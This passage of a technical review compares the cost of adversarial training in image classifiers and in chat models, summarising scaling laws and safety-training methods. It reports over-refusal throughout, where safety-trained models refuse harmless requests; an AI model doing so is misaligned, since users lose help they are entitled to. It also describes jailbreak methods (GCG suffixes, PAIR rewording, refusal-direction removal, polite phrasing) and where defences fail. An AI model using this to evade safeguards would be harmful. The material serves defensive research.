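With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training examples, the fitted law is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Poorer images raise this floor, and adding more of them helps less. The law predicted the two held-out sets well. It didn't describe the very worst images, and small networks trained on very large datasets did worse than it predicts, so Bartoldson and colleagues excluded both from the fit.

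They converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L .$$

The table shows what these formulas imply if a developer starts from the record network, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million examples, and increases both numbers by the same factor.

| Computation, relative to the 2024 record | Best synthetic images (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
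|---|---|---|
| Same | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| 100 times | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 times | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The first prediction almost exactly matches the record network's 73.71%. Some of that agreement is luck, because the record was measured under AutoAttack, while the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a percentage point higher. Perfect training images would improve accuracy about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. With images from 2024 generators, scaling up would not raise accuracy past about 84%.

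Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching the plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their human raters scored about 90% on the same attacked images, which makes the plateau more believable. But it is 16 points above the accuracy of any network they trained. A second formula that fits the data about as well has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the plateau near 87%.

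The law also describes only one family of networks, WideResNets. For a WideResNet with the same size, number of training examples and image quality as Wu's best transformer, it predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD, and so perhaps 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer reached almost 75%. A better architecture can therefore beat the law's predictions, and might have a different plateau.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), by Debenedetti and colleagues, had reached a similarly discouraging conclusion from fewer experiments: extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Their scaling law had no term for image quality, so it couldn't predict the gain from a better image generator.

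### Why one training example costs so much

For the WideResNets in these experiments, adversarial training takes about 7,822 operations per weight per example, compared with the usual 6 for a language model. That is more than a thousand times as many, but most of the difference is unrelated to the attacks.

Part of the difference is how the two fields count examples. For a language model, an example is one token, which is a word or part of one, and the model uses each weight about once per token. For a WideResNet, an example is a whole picture, and the network uses each weight about 145 times per picture on average, because it applies the weight at many positions.

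The attack accounts for a factor of nine. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes through the network: one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. With ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss, the count is

- 20 for the attack, since each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes gradients only for the pixels;
- 1 for the output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses as its reference;
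- 2 for the outputs on the attacked and unaltered images in the loss;
- 4 for the backward pass that updates the weights, which has to cover both images.

The total is 27 forward passes, or nine times the ordinary compute. Multiplying 9 by 145 gives the factor of about 1,300 between 7,822 and 6. A developer estimating the compute needed to apply the same ten-step method to another kind of model should start from the factor of nine.

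### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

Bartoldson's law is empirical, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offered a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to be large. A network can usually fit n training labels with roughly n parameters. They proved that if it also has to be smooth, so that small changes to the input can't change its output much, it needs roughly nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

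They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For a network with p parameters that fits its training data, and inputs scaled to length 1, this constant is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The labels must contain some noise, so that even the best possible predictor could not predict them perfectly from the inputs, and the network must fit the training labels more closely than that predictor could. This requires memorising some of the noise.

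The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen without seeing the labels. When inputs have many dimensions and roughly follow a bell curve, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of them, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function is very unlikely to match the noise in n labels. If its Lipschitz constant is K, the chance is roughly e to the power −nd/K². A network with p parameters can represent only about e to the power p meaningfully different functions, so if p is much smaller than nd/K², almost certainly none of them will match the noise. Rearranging this condition gives the formula above.

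For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has fewer weights than this, and Bartoldson's best network has more. The law isn't precise enough to show that robust networks have only just become large enough, because it leaves out constant factors and photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If d is replaced with Prach and Lampert's estimate of about 28, nd falls to 1.4 million, which nearly every network in use exceeds.

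The law also sets only a minimum number of parameters. A network that meets it may still be fragile, and the proof doesn't cover accuracy on new images. It is even less clear that the law applies to training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, because a network that sees most of them only once or twice has little chance to memorise their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good images, developers should increase parameters and examples at about the same rate, as the law would suggest. But the best-known scaling law for ordinary language models leads to the same conclusion, so this isn't evidence that robustness has a special requirement.

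### More classes and larger pictures

Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower. A network by Wang, Pang and colleagues again leads RobustBench, with 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier has 96.08% standard accuracy, so the gap is still about 21 points.

Much of that gap reflects differences in architecture and pretraining. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has only 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues trained a robust version with a million synthetic images, and it had 62.08% standard and 31.40% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues used 50 million better synthetic images and reached 72.58% and 38.83%, which reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 18.7 points to 8.2. Wu's largest transformer had 82.45% standard accuracy, higher than the ordinary WideResNet, but only 44.07% robust accuracy.

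On ImageNet, researchers usually allow each colour value to change by no more than 4. Bunzel averaged the standard accuracy of the robust networks published each year and compared that average with the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier up to then.

| Year | Robust networks, average | Best ordinary classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.56% | 87.54% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 60.25% | 90.20% | 30.0 |
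| 2022 | 72.64% | 91.00% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 75.88% | 91.00% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 77.35% | 91.00% | 13.7 |

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has halved since 2020, even though 29 of the 30 robust networks used no extra training data. Better architectures probably explain much of the improvement, since many of the later networks use transformers or modern convolutional designs. The robust networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. One is 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary figures from networks trained with an older recipe, which slightly favours the robust network.

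In 2024, researchers adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion captioned web images, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The model beat the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points under the usual limit on how much each colour value can change, and by 14.2 and 12.9 points under two other measures of the size of a change. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by less than eight points from 2020 to 2024. ImageNet networks may have had more room to improve, since almost all earlier ones had used only the original dataset.

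### Robustness from scale alone

Larger models may also become harder to fool without any adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed the colours of ImageNet pictures, laid geometric patterns over them, pasted in other objects, and added blur and similar defects. They also used drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of pictures it classified correctly before the change but incorrectly afterward.

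The average success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually train on more images, so the two effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data dropped to 0.46 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of model size was still 12.5 points.

The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web had slightly higher rates. These comparisons don't isolate any single cause, since the models also differ in architecture and training method.

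These results don't show that large ordinary models would withstand AutoAttack. The changes in this study are often easy to see, and, unlike in AutoAttack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's weights. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, so their 10.3% and Bartoldson's 73.71% measure different things.

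They also tried a form of adversarial training, which gives a more direct comparison with scale. They trained an existing ResNet-50 for three more passes through ImageNet, with a geometric pattern overlaid on half the pictures. Before this training, even faint patterns easily caused it to make mistakes. Afterwards, it was one of the two models closest to human performance on such pictures. The other was a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters, trained on over a hundred times as many images.

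However, the ResNet-50's new robustness carried over only to patterns with other shapes, sizes and angles, not to patterns in unfamiliar colours. The larger DINOv2 models resisted many kinds of change without being trained on any of them. Adversarial training is therefore a much more efficient way to resist an attack that the developer can specify in advance. Scale seems to help more broadly, but it hasn't been shown to stop an attacker who can use the model's gradients.

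### What the extra computation bought

The standard accuracy lost at a given level of robustness has shrunk a great deal. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 has 87.50% standard and 63.38% robust accuracy. A network of the same design from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is about as robust, at 63.89%, but has 93.69% standard accuracy and used a tenth as many synthetic images. An ordinarily trained network of this design has 96.0% standard accuracy, so the loss fell from 8.5 points to 2.3 in two years. The remaining loss may be a little larger, because extra images would probably help the ordinary network too.

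The shortfall in robustness has been harder to close. The table splits it into standard error and boundary error, which consists of mistakes that appear only under attack.

| Network | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Wu, 2025 | 4.2% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Wu's transformer set its record entirely by misclassifying fewer ordinary images. Its boundary error is slightly higher than that of Bartoldson's network, and an attacker can still make it misclassify more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Most, but not all, of those images still show their original class after the attack.

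Larger training runs have also brought diminishing returns. The next table estimates the training compute for four WideResNets, using Bartoldson's estimate of 7,822 operations per weight per training example and, for the first three, the training lengths that Wu and colleagues list.

| Network | Weights | Training examples | Operations | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, 2022 | 36 million | 20 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 88.10% | 61.51% |
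| Wang and Pang, 2023, smaller | 36 million | 120 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang and Pang, 2023, larger | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Each network took six or seven times as much computation as the one before it. The first increase, which also came with better synthetic images, raised standard accuracy by 4.3 points and robust accuracy by 5.8 points. The last increase raised them by 0.4 and 3.0 points.

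Better methods have lowered the computation needed for a given result. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling law to choose a network less than a third the size of Wang and Pang's larger WideResNet, and trained it on more images for the same total computation. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point higher, with nearly the same standard accuracy. Wu's smaller transformer used 44% fewer operations per image than Wang and Pang's network and trained on the same number of examples, yet its standard accuracy was 1.1 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.6 points higher.

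Developers can also reduce the compute the attack needs by using fewer steps, but these fast methods are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in half its runs, and a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs that used it. The resulting ResNet-18 had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.21% on the leaderboard for a well-known fast method from 2020 with a very similar network. In the 2026 paper's comparison, which took its baselines from published results, only a method with several attack steps did better, and it needed several times as much compute.

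## What adversarial training costs language models

Language models read words, and most now write replies instead of choosing a class, so neither the attack nor the loss of accuracy carries over exactly from image networks. The first researchers to try adversarial training on text stayed close to the image method and often found that it raised accuracy.

### Shifting embeddings instead of words

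A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, a developer can shift the embedding slightly, which isn't possible with the word itself. Around 2020, several groups did this while adapting BERT, an early language model, to tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) took a few gradient steps on the embeddings, as in PGD, and trained the model to keep its answer. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2020) penalised the model for changing its output when the embeddings moved slightly, much as the second term of TRADES does.

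Adversarial training with FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains were small and both models are long out of date, but image networks usually lost several points of accuracy when trained adversarially.

The likely reason is that these changes act as regularisation. They make the output vary smoothly around each training example, which reduces overfitting when a task has few examples. Adversarial training had sometimes helped image networks for the same reason when images were scarce. Developers could also pick whatever size of change gave the best accuracy, because no attacker was involved. A shifted embedding usually matches no word, so a user couldn't carry out the attack by typing. The GLUE scores therefore don't show how much accuracy a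 model would lose by resisting a real attacker.

### From pixels to prompts

People attack a chat model to get replies that its developer has trained it to withhold. Adversarial training for language models needs a replacement for each part of the set-up used for images.

| | Image classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | up to ε per colour value | extra tokens added to a request, or a new wording with the same aim |
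| Correct output | the original label | a refusal or another safe reply |
| Robustness | robust accuracy | attack success rate |
| Ordinary performance | standard accuracy | benchmark scores, quality of conversation, harmless requests answered |

Because of the factor in the first row, training takes a lot of compute. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token additions to a prompt, with no smooth path between them for a gradient to follow. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) identifies the search for strong attacks as the step that limits adversarial training on real prompts.

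The last row shows why the cost is harder to measure for a chat model than for a classifier, which has a single standard accuracy. A chat model can keep its exam scores and still refuse harmless requests, such as a request to tell a child a story.

### R2D2

Early attempts to train chat models adversarially didn't work well. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) credits the first success to R2D2. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues had introduced R2D2 earlier that year in *HarmBench*, which also provided a widely used set of harmful test requests.

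1. Take a batch of 32 harmful requests and 224 ordinary conversations.
2. For each harmful request, run a few steps of GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to look for a string of tokens to append. The aim is to make one particular harmful reply more likely.
3. On the attacked request, make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
4. On the ordinary conversations, train the model to give the usual helpful replies.

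Write x for the harmful request, δ for the attack, y for the refusal and ŷ for the harmful reply. With x′ and y′ for an ordinary request and its reply, the loss is

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

Mazeika and colleagues found they needed the last term because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything. This term resembles the accuracy term in TRADES, but TRADES attacks every training image, while R2D2 attacks only the harmful requests, which make up an eighth of each batch. R2D2's loss doesn't require the model to treat all variations of an ordinary request alike.

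### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues returned to shifting embeddings, this time to make models more secure. They hoped that a model trained to resist shifts no user could produce would also resist attacks written in real tokens. Their first method, CAT, keeps R2D2's three loss terms but replaces its attack with embedding shifts.

1. Start from the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps, each of which shifts the embeddings in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely. Keep the shift of every token within a limit ε, set as a fraction of the average size of an embedding.
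3. Update the model with the three terms, using seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

The second term of the loss can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. When training reduced this term too far, models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues remove almost all of its effect once it falls below a set value.

Their second method, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It measures how far the model has moved from the original model f₀:

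$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. At that point, the trained model's odds of a refusal over the harmful reply under attack are e² (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. Beyond that the loss rises again, so training does not reward making the model ever more certain to refuse.

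The saving in computation is very large. The table counts forward and backward passes through the model. Its third row, which follows from the paper's formulas, compares each method with the same training run without attacks.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one request | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Multiple of the same run without attacks | 144 | 2.1 | 6 |
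| Seconds per update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

CAPO needs about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. Part of that reduction comes from shorter training and smaller batches. Compared with training without attacks, CAT and CAPO increase computation by less than the factor of nine for image networks trained with TRADES and ten attack steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with GCG and with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request until it works. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations out of ten.

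| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| with CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| with CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| with CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
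| R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

These numbers are rough. The attacks covered 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the 99% can't be exact because that test also has 40 requests. The paper is also inconsistent. Its results table lists the defended Zephyr model under CAPO, though the rest of the paper treats it as CAT, and the text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%.

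Resistance to the embedding attack carried over to attacks that use real tokens. GCG's success rate fell by at least 20 points for every model in the table, although PAIR still worked about as well as before on two of the three CAT models. MMLU scores fell by two to four points with CAT and CAPO. Conversational ability declined more, with Zephyr's MT-Bench score dropping by 1.77.

It isn't clear that the attacks caused these losses. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with CAPO's objective but no attacks, its MMLU score fell by 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 points with attacks, and the model became no more robust. So fine-tuning on refusals seems to have been enough to lower Phi-3-mini's score. By contrast, when they trained Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, without attacks, its MMLU score hardly changed and its score on an easy science test rose by 9.4 points. With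 attacks, those scores fell by 1.4 and 2.6 points.

A developer can also push robustness much too far. In a sweep of β on Gemma, GCG was least successful at making harmful replies likely at the lowest values, but MMLU accuracy dropped to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Like Zhang's TRADES curve, this one doesn't show the best achievable trade-off, and Xhonneux and colleagues expect better tuning alone to improve the results.

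### Safe in one format, useful in another

In the table, R2D2 scores higher than Zephyr on MMLU but answers fewer than half of a set of requests as harmless as explaining photosynthesis. Xhonneux and colleagues traced this discrepancy to how researchers run the two tests.

Users' messages always reach a chat model inside a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Safety tests use the template too, but MMLU and similar exams normally leave it out. A model can therefore refuse almost everything when the template is present and still do well on an exam without it.

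Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template and counted how many each model refused. The original models they list refused none, R2D2 refused 308, and their own CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. That is a much smaller advantage over R2D2 than the table suggests. The other CAT models refused between 5 and 20, and the CAPO models refused at most two.

R2D2's refusals also depended on wording. The harmful requests in the training set were mostly blunt commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands phrased that way. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording also got it to answer some harmful requests. It had learned a pattern that predicted harm in the training data but had little to do with harm itself. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in MNIST networks that rely on the number of bright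 pixels.

Weak attacks had exaggerated the robustness of image defences such as PixelDefend. This flaw made R2D2 look more useful than it was.

### Larger models, more examples and more attacks

All the chat models in these tests were small by commercial standards. To study the effect of size, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters on classification tasks, including spotting spam, judging film reviews and deciding which of two conversations was less harmful. The attacker could add a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the text.

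Increasing size alone didn't reliably make models harder to fool. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times larger than another from the same family but easier to fool. Adversarial training helped models of every size resist attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and trained the models on a mixture of attacked and unaltered ones. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%.

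Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during this training, probably because the attack adds a string and leaves the original text intact. A classifier that learns to ignore the string therefore loses no information. In one task, the instructions tell the model to disregard anything after the two words it has to compare. The permitted changes also never altered the correct answer, which Howe and colleagues guaranteed by construction for two tasks and checked by hand on samples from the others. Among the image results, the closest match is rotated photographs, where adversarial training also raised standard accuracy.

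Larger models reached a given level of robustness after fewer rounds of adversarial training, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall. The amounts were still small. For one family of models on the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computation used for pretraining reduced the success rate of a fairly strong attack from 50% to under 10%. That training used about as much computation as ten such attacks.

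Howe and colleagues then asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more computation. For each model size, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. Every slope was below 1, so the attacker can maintain the same success rate with a proportionately smaller increase. At a slope of 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its computation to make the attacker double its own.

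For the same amount of compute used on defence, larger models take more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from simple classifiers and one style of attack, and it assumes that the defender knows where in the text the attack will appear. Models trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text resisted strings placed near the end, especially if the models were large, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

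### Training an attacker alongside the model

GCG produces strings that look like gibberish, but people who attack chat models mostly write sentences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a second language model as the attacker. Its method, AdvGame, repeats these steps.

1. Start with a harmful or a harmless request, and have the attacker reword it in two ways that keep its meaning.
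2. Have the defender, the model that users will get, answer each version twice.
3. Ask a judge model which answer is better. For a harmless request, the more helpful answer wins. For a harmful one, the winner is the answer that better steers the user to safe information on a related subject.
4. Reward the attacker for the opposite mistakes, which are help with a harmful request and evasion of a harmless one.
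5. Update both models towards the winning outputs.

The attacker thus also targets harmless requests, which R2D2 and CAT do not, and over-refusal counts as a successful attack. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, used a single model as both attacker and defender and treated every loss for the defender as a gain for the attacker. Paulus and colleagues objected that such an attacker can win by making the defender produce nonsense.

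In the table, Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers on hard questions. WildJailbreak and XSTest contain harmless prompts that may look dangerous.

| Model | MMLU | Arena-Hard | WildJailbreak, harmless answered | XSTest, harmless answered | PAIR success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 55.5 | 100% | 82.4% | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 71.9 | 52.2 | 98.4% | 82.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
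| with AdvGame | 71.8 | 61.3 | 94.4% | 81.2% | 7.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3 | 33.6 | 98.8% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 64.8 | 13.6 | 72.8% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| with AdvGame | 69.1 | 41.0 | 69.9% | 88.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% |

AdvGame does not appear to hurt performance on exams or in conversation, although another language model judges Arena-Hard, the conversation benchmark, and may score highly the style that AdvGame's own judge rewarded. Paulus and colleagues describe the decrease in compliance with harmless prompts as slight, which is fair for Qwen, but the Llama model went from refusing about one in a hundred of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to three in ten. The same model answered more often on XSTest, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

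Paulus and colleagues generate AdvGame's training conversations with a running average of each model's weights. For Qwen, this small change reduced attack success on WildJailbreak's fixed prompts from 49.5% to 8.5% and left the Arena-Hard score almost the same. As with image networks, better training methods provided some robustness with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

### Reasoning models and their second thoughts

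Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their reasoning can go wrong at any step. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, scored each step for safety. In the cases they picked out, a model began by analysing a harmful request sensibly, drifted a little, and ended by helping. With harmless requests, a small doubt grew over several steps into a refusal.

They blame training data in which the reasoning never contains a mistake. To fix this, they use 1,000 examples with deliberate errors, written by a stronger model. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, then corrects itself and returns to refusing. In the other 200, it starts to treat a harmless request as dangerous, then corrects itself. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because the method doesn't search for worst-case inputs to the current model.

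The table compares AdvChain with two other safety-training sets, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. AdvChain and STAR-1 each have 1,000 examples, and RealSafe-R1 has 15,000. For the test with tampered reasoning, Zhu and colleagues gave each model the start of a reasoning chain that turned from refusal towards compliance and let the model continue.

| Safety training | HarmBench success | Success with tampered reasoning | XSTest, harmless refused | WildJailbreak, harmless refused |
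|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 54.7% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0% | 14.7% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

RealSafe-R1 has the best HarmBench score but refuses about two-thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. AdvChain is nearly as safe and refuses barely more of them than the original model. The composition of the training data explains much of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues included more examples of a model overcoming hesitation, while keeping the total at 1,000, the model refused fewer harmless prompts but became easier to attack. AdvChain therefore still has the trade-off, but it balances safety and over-refusal much better than the alternatives.

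Reasoning ability fell slightly, with five of six scores dropping by 0.6 to 2.0 points across two models and three tests of mathematics and programming. The result with tampered reasoning deserves some caution, because Zhu and colleagues designed that attack themselves and it closely resembles their training examples.

### Attacks on the model's internal state

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed latent adversarial training, which applies the worst-case change to the activations in a hidden layer instead of to the input. Their attack raises the model's loss, as PGD does for images, whereas CAT's attack aims at a particular harmful reply. They reported that, compared with attacking the input, their method usually improved both resistance to new attacks and performance on clean data. Howe and colleagues suggest that such methods could improve the defender's slope, because the methods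 find attacks with far less computation than GCG.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) address a weakness in how models refuse requests. A model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along a certain direction, and removing that direction from the activations is often enough to stop the model from refusing. All six attacks they studied weakened this direction, so their training makes the model build backup directions for refusal.

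1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions found earlier, from every layer whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its output on harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Repeat several times.

Across five models, average attack success fell to 1.6%, and the models answered 88.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the over-refusal test. Coalson and Hong report that no other robust method they tested answered more. However, their training data included 200 harmless XSTest prompts, so a model might do worse on other kinds of borderline prompts.

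One of the earlier defences in their comparison lowered the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%. The model's score on general benchmarks fell by only 1.5 points, and the share of everyday requests it answered fell from 99.3% to 96.6%. But the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 72% to 30%. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks and everyday requests would have thought the defence barely affected the model's usefulness.

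### Losses that remain under stronger attacks

These comparisons are fair only if the defended model is robust, and testing with a fixed list of attack prompts overstates robustness. AdvGame's Qwen model gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench's prepared attacks, but to 25.3% when GCG attacked the model directly, which was no better than Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left unreadable strings, like those GCG produces, out of the training, reasoning that a separate filter can catch them. CAT's Mistral model withstood one automated attack completely but failed against PAIR on 77.5% of requests.

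Losses on exams look small and partly avoidable in models tested against attacks that adapt to them. The CAT version of Zephyr lost 3.6 points on MMLU and kept the success rates of GCG and PAIR at 10% or less. AdvGame lost at most 0.2 points and kept PAIR's success rate below 10%, though GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The damage to conversational ability in 2024 was more serious, but AdvGame's results suggest that better training can prevent it.

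Adversarial training repeatedly causes over-refusal, mostly of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The size of this loss varies greatly between methods and even between models trained by the same method, which is evidence against the idea that robustness requires a fixed loss. No single figure can summarize the loss, both because it varies so much and because each group chose its own attacks, judge and sample of requests. All of the defended chat models had eight billion parameters or fewer.

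Some newer methods combine attacks to close these gaps. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT adds some attacks made of real tokens to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to train as CAT or CAPO. The same paper cites evidence that training against added strings of one length can protect a model against much longer ones, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length.

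### Moving the cost to a filter

Developers can leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen replies as they are generated. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

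The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with a lightweight check of the model's own activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange in full, and that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

That figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates on XSTest or WildJailbreak. Few real requests come close to the forbidden subjects, whereas those tests consist largely of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. The filter may block a chemistry teacher's requests far more often than the average user's.

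Still, a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't lower the quality of any reply it lets through. The developer can also make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the model, much as Bai and colleagues could adjust the balance between their two image networks. But the filter uses extra compute in every conversation, and it protects only a model that the developer hosts, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

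## Which lessons carry over to safety training

Over-refusal in chat models is the closest counterpart to the loss of standard accuracy in image classifiers. In both cases, ordinary users get worse results because the developer was trying to stop attackers. All four causes of the loss in classifiers (conflicting data, scarce data, a poor objective and an overly strict target) could also occur in safety training, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

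### One prompt, two kinds of user

Even the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are well separated, but two requests to a chat model can be identical and still call for different responses. A locksmith and a burglar may type the same question about a lock, and if it is their first message, the model cannot tell them apart.

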